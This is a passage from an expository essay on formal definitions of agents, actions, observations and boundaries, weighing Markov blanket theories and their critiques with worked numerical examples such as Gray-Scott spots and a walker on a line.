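A glider meets these conditions. One heading down and to the right can occupy exactly the same cells as its mirror image, heading down and to the left, and everything outside those cells can be the same too. A step later, the two are different. Someone who knew every cell of the environment but nothing about the glider couldn't predict which way it would go, even though no randomness is involved. Biehl and Polani think this is why people call some events actions and others, like sunrises, merely events. In their view, actions come from mechanisms that are hidden from the observer or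 that the observer doesn't understand.

When an agent always occupies the same variables, some action is possible at time t if and only if the environment's present state doesn't fully determine the agent's next state. Formally, this means H(Aₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0, where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the agent's next state once the environment's present state is known.

The random-number program meets this condition only if the generator is inside the agent's boundary. The environment then provides no information about the program's output, which has an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. If the generator is outside, the environment contains r, which determines the output, so the program never acts.

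This idea of action is quite different from grouping the agent's states by effect. A relay that copies each bit it receives and passes it on never acts in this sense, because its environment determines what it does. But its two states affect whatever comes next in the line differently, so it has two actions under the causal test. A program that flips a bit in its private memory without affecting anything outside may act in Biehl and Polani's sense, but both values of the bit count as the same action under the causal test. Their condition seems to capture independence from the environment, whereas the causal test captures influence on it, and we usually expect both from an agent.

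They concede that purely random events also count as actions under their definition. They hope to exclude such events with a good list of entities or a further requirement about goals, but they don't yet have a formal definition of goals. They note that a random number generator can be useful to an agent, so it isn't clear that every random event should be excluded.

### Fine and coarse causes of an action

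In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) study a simulated agent whose actions are easy to list. Blocks of different sizes fall towards it one at a time, and it has to catch some sizes and avoid others, which it does correctly 97.7% of the time. The agent consists of 72 logic gates, two of which are its sensors, and it has two motors. It moves left if only the first motor is on, moves right if only the second is on, and stays where it is if both are on or both are off.

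The 72 gates have about 5 × 10²¹ possible states, but only the motors affect where the agent goes. The causal test therefore gives exactly three actions. Each sensor detects only whether a block is above it, at any height, so there are at most four observations.

Albantakis and colleagues then ask what causes an action, and whether the cause is among the gates or in a coarser description. They group the gates into seven larger elements: two sensors, three internal elements and two motors. The state of each larger element is the state of its output gate, read every four time steps of the gates.

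They measure the strength of a cause by how much more probable it becomes once we know the effect. Take a moment when the agent moves left, so the first motor is on and the second is off. The output of each motor is an AND gate, which is on only if both of its inputs were on a step earlier:

- The first motor is on, so both of its inputs must have been on. Without that knowledge, the probability of this would be 1/4, so the strength is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
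- The second motor is off, and one of its inputs was off. Knowing that the motor is off raises the probability of this from 1/2 to 2/3, so the strength is log₂ (4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

"Move left" is the combination of the two motor states. The two gates share no inputs, so at this level the combination has no cause beyond the two separate ones. But in the coarse description, the first sensor and two internal elements are together a cause of the combination, and this joint cause adds 0.35 bits to what the separate causes account for. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only the coarse description explains why the agent moved left.

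They grant that the gates are enough to predict everything the agent does, so the coarse level adds an explanation but no predictive power. That explanation may depend as much on the longer timescale as on the larger elements. Each larger element takes its state from a single gate, so the coarse cause is the state of three gates four steps earlier. Looking at the gates over four steps instead of one could identify the same three gates.

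The agent is also a favourable case, because the researchers built it so that the gates form neat modules and the environment changes only once every four steps of the gates. Their measure comes from integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness, and people who reject that theory's account of causes have little reason to accept the result.

### Effects that are almost equal

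The glider and the simulated agent are digital, so two states can have exactly the same effect. This almost never happens in a physical system. If one air molecule near a person's arm moves slightly faster, some molecule in the skin moves differently too. Under a strict causal test, nearly every microstate of the air would be a separate observation, and the summary would be as long as the full description.

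*E. coli* shows the same problem on a larger scale. In the curve Mattingly and colleagues fit to their measurements, the cell's response to a given percentage change in aspartate is proportional to c/(c + 0.81), where c is the background concentration in micromolar. The responses at 10 and 100 micromolar therefore differ by about 7%. Strictly, the same percentage change is a different observation at each of these backgrounds, though biologists reasonably say that at high concentrations the cell responds to relative changes and ignores the background.

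A tolerance is the natural remedy, but unlike exact equality, it doesn't always sort states into separate groups. Suppose an agent presses a button with probability 0.00, 0.08 or 0.16, depending on which of three states the environment is in, and we treat states as the same if their effects differ by less than 0.1. The first state then matches the second, and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third.

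If we link every state to its neighbours and call each chain a group, very different states can end up in the same group. All three states become one observation, but if there are further states at 0.24, 0.32 and so on up to 0.96, the same group contains an agent that never presses the button and an agent that almost always does.

Fixed intervals avoid such chains, but the grouping depends on where the intervals start. Intervals from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2 put the first two states together, while intervals of the same width with a border at 0.07 put the last two together. Two states on opposite sides of any border can have almost identical effects and still count as different observations.

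Sometimes the choice of tolerance doesn't matter. If the four possible effects are 0.01, 0.02, 0.97 and 0.98, any tolerance from 0.02 to 0.9 gives the same two groups. Engineers create such gaps deliberately. A digital circuit keeps its voltages close to one of two levels, and a traffic light has no colour halfway between red and green. When the effects cluster like this, the observations are almost as well defined as the glider's.

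How small a difference must be to be harmless also depends on what happens later. If one kind of air is safe and another has a 1% chance per hour of killing the person who breathes it, the probabilities of death over one hour differ by only 0.01, well within the tolerance. After 100 hours, everyone breathing the first kind is alive, but only about 37% of those breathing the second are.

Instead of a tolerance, we could fix the number of groups and choose the grouping with the least leakage. For the three states with effects 0.00, 0.08 and 0.16, suppose we want two groups. Measured by squared differences in probability, merging the first two states is exactly as bad as merging the last two. Measured by leakage in bits, the two options differ, and which is better depends on how often each state occurs:

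| How often the three states occur | Leakage if we merge the first two | Leakage if we merge the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.027 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 1%, 49.5% and 49.5% | 0.001 bits | 0.011 bits |

Unlike the exact test, the best approximate grouping depends on how often each state occurs. Two people who expect to find the same agent in different surroundings can therefore reasonably define its observations differently.

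## Markov blankets as a statistical test of a boundary

We can test a chosen boundary for leakage by holding the variables on it fixed and checking whether the inside still carries information about the outside. If it doesn't, those variables are a Markov blanket. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a theory of living things on this condition, and his critics have worked out in some detail when it fails.

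### The blanket condition

Let μ be the state of everything inside the boundary, η the state of everything outside, and b the state of the border. Then b is a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

for every value of b, so that the border screens off the inside from the outside.

Friston divides the border into sensory states and active states. Friston, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*, define the four kinds of state by what directly influences them:

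| State | Example for a cell | What directly influences it |
|---|---|---|
| External, η | Chemicals in the surroundings | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory, s | Chemical receptors | External, sensory and active states |
| Active, a | Protein filaments that move the cell | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal, μ | Concentrations inside the cell | Sensory, active and internal states |

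In the table, external and internal states never influence each other directly. The equation describes probabilities, and much of the dispute about blankets concerns whether the table's pattern of influence guarantees that the equation holds.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks. These are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

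A variable's Markov blanket includes the other causes of its effects because independent causes can become related once we know their shared effect. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm that either movement or a power surge can set off. Suppose each happens on 10% of nights, independently. On a night when the alarm sounds, the probability of movement is 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Movement becomes certain if we then learn that there was no surge, and its probability falls back to 10% if we learn that there was one. Statisticians call a joint effect like the alarm a collider.

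### Short-range forces and the primordial soup

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that Markov blankets arise wherever things interact through short-range forces. A molecule in the middle of a cell can't push on a molecule in the surrounding water except through the molecules between them, so the states of distant parts should be independent given the states of the parts in between. He also claimed, much more ambitiously, that the inside of any system with a blanket will appear to make Bayesian inferences about the outside. This claim is part of what he calls the free energy principle.

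Friston illustrated the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that exert short-range forces on each other. After running it, he recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and chose the eight most densely connected as the inside. He used Pearl's rule to find their blanket, then classified the blanket particles affected by external particles as sensory and the rest as active. In the resulting picture, the blanket surrounds the eight particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

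Bruineberg and colleagues are unimpressed by the picture, because in a dense soup with short-range forces, the particles that affect a cluster will be the ones around it. They also point out that the picture depends on many choices. Friston ignored the Newtonian forces between the particles, a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have given a different network, and nothing in the theory requires the inside to have eight particles. The use of Pearl's rule is also questionable, because the rule applies to networks without loops, but particles in a soup affect each other in both directions.

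### Why influence through the border is not enough

Loops and memory can break the blanket condition even when all influence passes through the border. Suppose the thermometer in the warm-or-cold room takes a fresh reading every second, with independent errors, and an agent remembers only the previous reading. The room affects the agent only through the display. If the display now shows "warm", the room is warm with probability 0.9. That probability rises to 0.99 if the agent's memory also holds "warm", and drops to 0.5 if it holds "cold". Given the display, the memory and the room still share 0.21 bits of information, because the memory holds the previous reading, which the display has since replaced.

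Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, therefore treat the pattern of influence and the blanket as conditions that can each hold without the other. They study weakly coupled linear systems with random noise, the simplest systems that can have the required loops. In these systems, the blanket condition holds only for a very narrow range of parameters, and it requires a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have.

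An example shows why symmetry matters. Take three fluctuating quantities in a row, representing the outside, the border and the inside. Each receives independent noise of the same strength, drifts back towards zero, and is pushed by its neighbours in proportion to their values. If neighbours push each other equally hard, the inside and outside are exactly independent once the border is known. If the pushes go only inwards and are each as strong as the drift back to zero, a correlation of about −0.04 remains. With pushes a tenth as strong, it shrinks to about −0.000006. Aguilera and colleagues agree that blankets typically survive when coupling is very weak.

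*Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) concludes that Markov blankets are highly unusual in living systems, because interactions there are asymmetric and form loops. An example of asymmetry is that a lamp affects an eye much more than the eye affects the lamp.

Friston and his colleagues Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr had already accepted part of this criticism. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), they specify extra conditions under which short-range influence produces a blanket, and admit that early versions of the theory did not state its restrictions explicitly. The conditions concern "solenoidal flow", the part of a system's motion that keeps circulating, as in a stirred cup of tea. Roughly, this circulation must not link the internal and active states with the sensory and external ones.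 *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), a comment on Aguilera and colleagues, adds that the link between influence and blankets is particularly strong if the circulation between any two states does not depend on a third.

Other defenders argue from the size of the system. *On Bayesian mechanics* claims that essentially all physical systems have blankets. It cites a result that, for a broad class of systems, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket approaches one as the number of variables grows. This is a good reply to the charge that blankets are rare. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular cell's membrane is a blanket, since a large system can have a blanket somewhere other than where a biologist would draw the border.

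### The temperature inside a cell

Ambient temperature is a hard case for any boundary around a cell. Heat spreads across a micrometre of water in roughly ten microseconds and through a cell membrane in less than a nanosecond. For almost any process that matters to a bacterium in a pond, the water, the membrane and the cell's interior are therefore at the same temperature. If the pond warms by 10 °C, many chemical reactions inside the cell run about twice as fast, so the environment seems to affect the interior without going through a sense organ.

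Friston and colleagues respond that "internal" and "external" should not be taken too literally as places. They suggest restoring the blanket either by adding an intervening variable, such as the temperature within the membrane, or by counting the temperature inside the cell as a sensory state, which then influences internal states such as the rates of enzymatic reactions.

Adding the membrane's temperature to the sensory states works for heat conducted through the membrane, but some energy gets in without warming the membrane first. For example, sunlight passes through the membrane of a plant cell and the chlorophyll inside absorbs it, so the sensory states would also have to include the light at the membrane.

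If we count the inner temperature as sensory, the boundary no longer follows any surface. At the same place in the cell, the temperature is part of the boundary and the concentration of an enzyme is part of the inside. This is legitimate if a boundary divides variables instead of atoms, as in the example of the two stairway switches. But we could do the same for every other route into an agent. For example, we could count the concentration of a psychedelic compound in a diner's brain as a sensory state, and the mushroom would no longer violate the boundary. No boundary can fail the test if we may relabel variables whenever we find leakage, so we have to fix the list of boundary variables before we look at the data.

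### A feature of the model or a border in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues think that the literature uses "Markov blanket" to mean two different things. A "Pearl blanket" is the set of variables in a statistical model that one needs to estimate another variable. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real border between an organism and its surroundings. They compare the first to the contour lines on a map and the second to the mountains. The mathematics of Pearl blankets is well established, but it doesn't show that every blanket in a model corresponds to a border in the world.

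The paper's main example is the knee-jerk reflex. The spinal neurons that make a leg kick can fire because a doctor's hammer hits the tendon or because the patient's brain sends a command. If we treat the brain's command as the inside, Pearl's rule puts the hammer in its blanket, because the hammer is another cause of the same effect. This is statistically correct, since once we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer hit the tendon makes a command from the brain less likely, just as a power surge makes movement less likely when the alarm sounds. But nobody would call the hammer one of the patient's sensory states.

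In a published reply, Rainer Spiegel, a physician, objects that the knee-jerk reflex doesn't involve commands from the brain, and that leaving them out of the model removes the problem. He is right about the reflex, but patients can also kick on purpose, so the leg's movement has both causes. Spiegel himself expects the problem to return once the model includes other influences on the reflex, such as hormonal disorders.

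Bruineberg and colleagues also argue that blankets depend on the choice of model. The last cause before the brain could be the light at the retina, the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last channel. Each level of detail puts the blanket somewhere else. They conclude that anyone looking for a real boundary must first justify using one model over another, and that it is then unclear what the blanket adds.

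The philosopher Mark Sprevak, in *What realism about agents requires*, replies that a theory of agents need not give a single boundary. Cells, people and nations can all count as agents, even though some are parts of others. We have to specify which kind of agent we mean before we can ask where it ends, and choosing the variables is part of specifying it. Sprevak compares this to measuring someone's mean coffee consumption, where the number depends on whether we count cups or millilitres but is still a fact about how much that person drinks.

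Other replies also soften the contrast. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposes a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", on the grounds that an agent needs a causal model of its own boundary to work out what its actions do.

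Sprevak's answer seems right about the number of boundaries, and it fits the examples in which several cuts describe a process equally well. It also suggests that, once someone has chosen the variables, a blanket can add a factual test of whether those variables screen off the inside from the outside, which they may fail to do.

### Self-replicating chemical spots

The physicist John E. Pearson showed in 1993 that a simple simulated chemical reaction can produce spots that grow, divide, compete and die. His October 2026 preprint, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tests whether the edge of a spot is a Markov blanket.

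The reaction involves a substrate U, which flows in steadily, and an activator V, which turns U into more V. If u and v are their concentrations, then

∂u/∂t = D_u∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The terms with ∇² describe diffusion, uv² is the rate of the reaction, F sets the supply of U, and F + k is the rate at which V disappears. Neighbouring places influence each other only through diffusion, so these spots should be good candidates for Friston's argument about short-range forces.

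Pearson used a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, on which a typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. He summarised the inside of each spot by the average of v in its core, and the outside by the average of v in a ring 24 pixels wide around it. His blanket was the net flux of each chemical across the spot's edge, meaning the amount that diffuses out minus the amount that diffuses in. He collected 96,315 observations of spots from a single long run.

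The spots met two of Friston's other requirements fairly well. They keep their place and shape for a long time compared with the chemistry around them, although the fluxes do not change more slowly than the outside does. The exchange also has a clear direction, with U flowing in and V flowing out in every case. Pearson gives this direction little weight because he had identified the spots by their high v.

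The blanket condition failed. Without holding anything fixed, the inside and outside had a correlation of −0.240. Holding flux fixed changed this to −0.190, which removes about 38% of the variance they share. A blanket should remove nearly all of it. To catch nonlinear relationships as well, Pearson estimated the mutual information:

| What is held fixed | Dependence between inside and outside |
|---|---|
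| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Net flux of both chemicals | 0.130 nats |
| Concentrations of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 nats |

Holding flux fixed raised the dependence by about 73%, and did so in all 20 random subsamples. Part of the contrast with the linear result may arise because the linear test held fixed only one combination of the two fluxes. Pearson notes that holding both fixed leaves a larger correlation.

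He checked several other explanations, including crowding, the age of the spots and random drift of the whole grid, and none removed the effect. He also tried picking out spots with a fixed threshold for v instead. The linear correlation given flux then fell to −0.068 if he included spots that touch, but the mutual information still rose, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The exception was pairs of touching spots taken on their own, for which conditioning on flux removed more than half of an already small dependence.

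### Why holding net flux fixed creates dependence

Pearson's explanation is that flux is a collider, like the burglar alarm. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Suppose the concentrations inside and outside are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. If the net flux corresponds to a difference of 1, the pair must be 2 inside and 1 outside, or 3 inside and 2 outside. The flux and the inside concentration together therefore determine the outside concentration. On average, holding the flux fixed raises the mutual information between the two concentrations from 0 to 0.97 bits.

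The concentration at the edge also depends on both sides, but it is a state of chemicals that go on to diffuse in both directions, so it carries some influence from each side to the other. Holding it fixed removed only about a fifth of the dependence between the two sides, so it was a poor Markov blanket too.

This is a reason not to use net exchange as an agent's action or observation. In the example of the person reading in a room, the skin radiates 500 watts per square metre and receives 420 from the walls, for a net flow of 80. Warmer skin in a warmer room could produce the same net flow. Recording only the 80 watts mixes a fact about the agent with a fact about its environment, so anyone who then learns the skin's temperature can work out the temperature of the walls. Recording the two flows separately is better, because the 500 watts depend only on the skin and can be part of the agent's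 action, while the 420 depend only on the walls and can be part of its observation.

Net flux is still needed to calculate how the amount of substrate in one of Pearson's spots changes, because the change equals the net flux into the spot across its edge, plus the supply, minus the amount the reaction uses up. A variable can be necessary for predicting how a system changes even if it is useless for screening the system off from its surroundings.

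### A thick blanket around nothing

Pearson then asked how much of the surrounding field one would have to hold fixed to get a working blanket. He took a band around each spot, summarised it by three averages of each chemical, and measured how much the inside still revealed about a shell just beyond the band. For comparison, he did the same for disks of equal size in places where there was no spot:

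| Width of the band, in pixels | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots, in nats | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Dependence for empty disks, in nats | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

Mutual information can't be negative, so values at or below zero are noise in the estimate. The figure for spots with flux alone is higher than the earlier 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently for this test.

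At 24 pixels (about one radius) and beyond, the dependence for spots is at most 0.005 nats. Spots therefore have a blanket of sorts, which is fairly compact if measured by how many numbers its summary contains. But its area is more than three times that of the spot, and the empty disks also have a blanket, at only 16 pixels. Pearson concludes that the screening is a property of any field in which influence spreads by diffusion. In this test, spots differ from empty disks only in that their influence reaches about 8 pixels further.

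In the experiment, empty disks of background passed the Markov blanket test more easily than organism-like spots did, so passing it can't be what distinguishes agents from everything else. Short-range coupling did still produce a blanket, as Friston predicted.

Pearson notes that the experiment covers one chemical model with one set of parameters, and that he did not search through all possible blankets. The experiment also reduces the inside and outside to a single average each. This averaging can't explain why the edge failed, because two summaries never share more information than the full states they summarise. But the thick band may not work for the full states, which could share information that the averages miss.

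He also tests the spots at a single instant, although a blanket may be better understood in terms of history. The agent that remembers a thermometer reading would fail the same kind of test, even though nothing bypasses the thermometer's display. The simulation is also deterministic, whereas Friston's theory assumes random fluctuations. Finally, the borders of the spots depend on the concentrations, which could introduce some statistical dependence.

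The preprint is also relevant to Friston's claim about inference. Using one way of applying Friston's formula, Pearson calculated a free energy for each spot and found that it rises before the spot divides and falls afterwards. A much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, follows almost the same curve. The equations for u and v fully determine what the spots do, so this pattern in the free energy is no evidence that they infer anything.

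### Measuring leakage in each direction

The blanket equation is symmetrical, and it doesn't indicate which side influences the other. The mathematician Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, has proposed a definition of boundaries that keeps the two directions apart and lets a boundary be imperfect. He divides the border into a part that mainly the inside controls and a part that mainly the outside controls. These correspond to active and sensory states, so his two measures of leakage can be written in the notation used above:

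infiltration = I(μₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ ; ηₜ | μₜ, aₜ, sₜ)

exfiltration = I(sₜ₊₁, ηₜ₊₁ ; μₜ | aₜ, sₜ, ηₜ)

Infiltration measures how much information the outside adds about the agent's next state when we know the agent's present state and its border. Exfiltration measures how much information the inside adds about the next state of the environment and the sensory border when we know everything else. If both are zero, all influence passes through the border in the proper direction.

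By these measures, the agent with the thermometer has no leakage. Its next memory is a copy of the present display, whatever the room is like, so infiltration is zero. Its memory has no effect on the room or on the next reading, so exfiltration is zero too. The memory and the room share 0.21 bits at any one instant, but this information comes from an earlier, legitimate observation, and Critch's definition doesn't count it as leakage.

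*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language summary of Critch's proposal, gives viruses in the air as an example of infiltration and mind-reading as an example of exfiltration. The psychedelic mushroom is another case of infiltration. If the two plates look and taste the same, each is equally likely, and the compound reliably alters the diner's brain, then one bit of information reaches the brain without passing through the senses. The summary also stresses that organisms work to keep such leakage low. A bacterium, for instance, keeps its membrane intact and admits substances through gates and channels.

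Both measures depend on what actually varies. If a pond's temperature never changes, it contributes nothing to infiltration, however strongly it affects the cells in the pond. The causal test for observations does detect this effect, because it compares what would happen in different environments.

Small leaks can also add up. Critch suggests combining the leakage at different times by taking the maximum or an average, perhaps one that gives later times less weight. For the laptop with a secret bit, a single measurement of its current reveals only about 0.00002 bits. After a million measurements, someone who has kept all the readings knows the bit almost for certain. The total leakage is then close to one bit, but the average is only about a millionth of a bit per measurement and the maximum is also tiny, so only the total shows that the secret has leaked.

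Critch's definition also requires specifying which variables belong to the inside, the border and the outside at each moment, which is harder for an agent that moves. Some border variables don't fit naturally into his scheme. For example, net flux across the edge of a chemical spot depends on both sides, so neither the spot nor the environment mainly determines it.

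## Following an agent that moves and finding its boundary from data

An animal crossing a field occupies different places at different times, and its path depends on what it meets, so it is hard to say in advance which variables form its boundary.

### Eisenstat's argument

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has reported an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves. The argument starts from a diagram of variables joined by arrows, as in Pearl's work. If the diagram describes physics, each variable is the state of one small region of space at one moment. A blanket is a set of these variables, and it must be the same set however events turn out, because screening off is a property of the whole probability distribution, not of any one outcome.

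A Markov blanket can follow an agent that stands still or moves predictably. For example, the blanket around a train that always runs on time can consist of regions in Leeds at nine o'clock and regions in York at half past nine. But almost everything we would call an agent responds to its surroundings, so its path can vary. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives an earlier version of the argument, about a grasshopper that may hop in one of two directions. A blanket that covers both paths includes empty air, and one that covers only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer contains it once it hops.

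Waiting to see where the grasshopper lands doesn't help. Once we know the value of every variable, each one gives us no more information about the others, so every set of variables passes the test.

A different model would avoid the problem by having one variable for the grasshopper's state at each moment, wherever it is. But building that model requires already knowing which part of the world is the grasshopper, so the blanket is no longer needed to find it.

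### A walker on a line

Suppose a walker starts in cell 0 of a long row of numbered cells. At every step, a lamp lights the whole row red or green with equal probability, but fog makes each cell independently show the wrong colour one time in ten. The walker looks at the cell on its right, then moves one cell right if that cell looks green and one cell left if it looks red.

We can try to enclose the walker between two fixed cells:

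| Fixed pair | Cells between them | Chance that the walker is between them after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 3 | 25% | 8% |
| −5 and 5 | 9 | 89% | 38% |
| −11 and 11 | 21 | 100% | 73% |
| −101 and 101 | 201 | 100% | 100% |

Only the last pair encloses the walker in every run of 100 steps, and at any moment 200 of the 201 cells between them are empty. Choosing a new pair for each step doesn't help much, because after t steps the walker can be in any of t + 1 cells.

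Wentworth replied that Eisenstat's notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that screens off one part of the world from another, including one computed from the microstate by a complicated rule. It doesn't have to be a set of variables from the original diagram. Demski accepted this and gave as examples the temperature of a person's skin and the light falling on it, which both have a value wherever the person goes.

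For the walker, the corresponding variable is the colour of the cell on its right. This colour determines the next step in every run, so the lamp adds no information about that step. The colour of cell 1 determines the next step only while the walker is in cell 0. When the walker is elsewhere, it responds to a different cell, which has its own error, and someone who knows the colour of cell 1 can still learn 0.21 bits about the next step from the lamp.

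### How to pick out the walker

To compute the colour on the walker's right, we have to find the walker. If the row contains nothing else, we can look for the occupied cell and read the colour of the cell to its right. But suppose a leaf is also blowing along the row, one cell at a time in random directions. Now two cells are usually occupied, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

We could start from cell 0 and follow its occupant from step to step. This fails if the leaf and the walker look alike, land in the same cell and then separate. A better rule is to choose the object whose moves match the colours on its right. The leaf matches half the time by luck, so its chance of matching ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

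Wentworth anticipated a similar objection, that if we know which function of the physical variables is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is. He thought this was basically correct. He still believed that agents' boundaries are Markov blankets, but that the simplest version of the idea is missing something related to the agent's location. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

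They both seem to be right about the walker. The matching rule doesn't mention any cell numbers, so we can write it down before the walk begins, without knowing where the walker will go. But the rule does contain a description of how the walker behaves, which the equation for a blanket doesn't supply. (The wider worry is that any choice of variables presupposes somebody's ontology.)

### Telling inputs from outputs

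Demski no longer endorses the original argument, and he reports that Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's reply. However, he points out that the reply loses the distinction between input and output. If a blanket consists of variables in a causal diagram, the arrows show which variables carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards, but an arbitrary function of the microstate has no arrows. Critch's version, which was the main target of Demski's post, needs this distinction. Critch also calls it an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket" in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*.

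Statistics alone may not distinguish an agent's inputs from its outputs. The colour on the walker's right always agrees with its next step, but this would also be true if the walker chose a direction first and then painted the cell to match. To find out whether the colour is an input or an output, someone could repaint the cell and see whether the walker's step changes.

A participant in the same discussion suggested building a second, coarser causal model and a map from physical interventions to interventions on its variables. Repainting cell 7 would then count as changing the walker's input if the walker is in cell 6, and as leaving it unchanged otherwise.

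The suggestion is only a sketch, and it has to deal with the same kind of ambiguity as the total cholesterol example. We can change the colour on the walker's right from red to green by repainting the cell or by moving the walker so that a green cell is on its right. The walker steps right in both cases, but it ends up in different places.

### What a moving pattern perceives

Biehl and Polani's entities are patterns in space and time, so their general definitions cover movement without needing one variable that stands for "the cell next to the agent". For example, a walk that goes right and then left is a different entity from a walk that goes right twice.

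To define what an entity perceives at time t, Biehl and Polani take all the entities that have the same history up to t. They then group together the possible surroundings that give the same probabilities for the entity's next state. All these entities are in the same place at time t, so the surroundings can be described by cell number. If the walker's path has led to cell 6, its two perceptions are "cell 7 is red" and "cell 7 is green". If its path has led to cell 9, its perceptions are about cell 10 instead.

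These perceptions are unique only if two entities with the same past never both occur in the same history and then differ. An amoeba that splits in two would break this condition if each half counted as a continuation of the original.

Biehl and Polani also divide actions into two types. In a value action, the entity occupies the same cells as in an alternative continuation, but the cells' contents differ. In an extent action, it occupies different cells. The standard loop allows only value actions, because it gives the agent the same variables in every possible history. If something inside the walker sometimes made it ignore the light, going left instead of right would be an extent action. Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents that can take extent actions are more capable.

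Renaming the cells at each step, so that the walker's cell is always called 0, does not always remove the movement. Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), explains when this fails. If two possible entities occupy the same cell at one moment, and one of them later moves while the other stays, no single renaming can make both stationary. This is very close to Eisenstat's argument, since a renaming, like a fixed blanket, has to be the same in every run.

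All these definitions still start from a list of entities, which has to come from a separate criterion.

### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) try to find the entities from measurements. They work within Friston's theory, but they grant that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object, because every microscopic element has one at every moment. To choose among these blankets, they add a principle of parsimony, under which the best way to divide a system into objects is the one that leads to the simplest good description of the whole system.

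The algorithm's input is a set of measurements for each element at each time. For a burning fuse, the elements are points along the fuse, and the measurements are the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at each point. The algorithm gives every element a label at every moment: S for external, B for boundary or Z for internal. It also fits three groups of summary variables, s, b and z, which describe the environment, the boundary and the inside. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested, the model for a single object has three parts:

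- **Summary variables.** The next values of s, b and z are a linear function of their present values, plus noise. The model sets the coefficients that would link s directly to z to zero.
- **Labels.** At each step, an element keeps its label or changes it with certain probabilities. It can't go directly from S to Z or from Z to S.
- **Measurements.** What we measure at an element is a linear function of the summary variables that match its label, plus noise. A label can have several "roles", each with its own function, so burned and unburned fuse can both count as environment.

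For the walker, a natural labelling would change as follows when it steps from cell 6 to cell 7:

| Cell | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label before the step | S | B | Z | B | S |
| Label after the step | S | S | B | Z | B |

The model allows each of these changes. If the walker jumped two cells at once, cell 8 would have to go directly from S to Z, which the model forbids.

The algorithm has to estimate the labels and the summary variables together, since each depends on the other. It uses its current estimate of the summary variables to calculate how probable each label is for each element. It then uses those probabilities to improve its estimate of the summary variables, updates the coefficients, and repeats. It tries to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the measurements, which favours models that fit well without unnecessary complexity. The search can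 settle on a poor solution, so Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times for each system and report the run with the highest bound.

In this model, screening off applies to whole histories. Once we know the entire history of b, the histories of s and z are independent, even if s and z are still related given only b's present value. The agent that remembers one thermometer reading passes this version of the test, because the reading it remembers is part of the display's history.

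### Swinging balls, a flame and a simulated cell

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five balls hanging in a row, where a ball swinging into one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method with fixed labels, based on the forces between the balls, always labelled the middle ball as the object. In its most common solution, the new algorithm labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. Balls belonged to the boundary only briefly, during collisions.

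So the "object" in the cradle is the swinging motion, which passes from one end of the row to the other, rather than any particular ball. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, the swinging balls on one side were the object, and those on the other side were the environment. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the toy in both of these ways.

The burning fuse example addresses a common objection to Markov blankets, that a flame has no fixed material for a blanket to enclose. The researchers trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 points in time. The algorithm labelled the reaction zone as the object and the zone's front and back edges as the boundary, and these labels moved along the fuse with the flame. In one simulation the flame went out partway through, and the object label disappeared at about the same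 time.

The fitted summary variables were less intuitive. The internal variable followed the release of heat, while the variable for the environment best tracked the flame's position. Some runs also labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, though these had lower scores. The fuse is the most convincing of the four tests because the best-scoring solution was also the one most people would choose.

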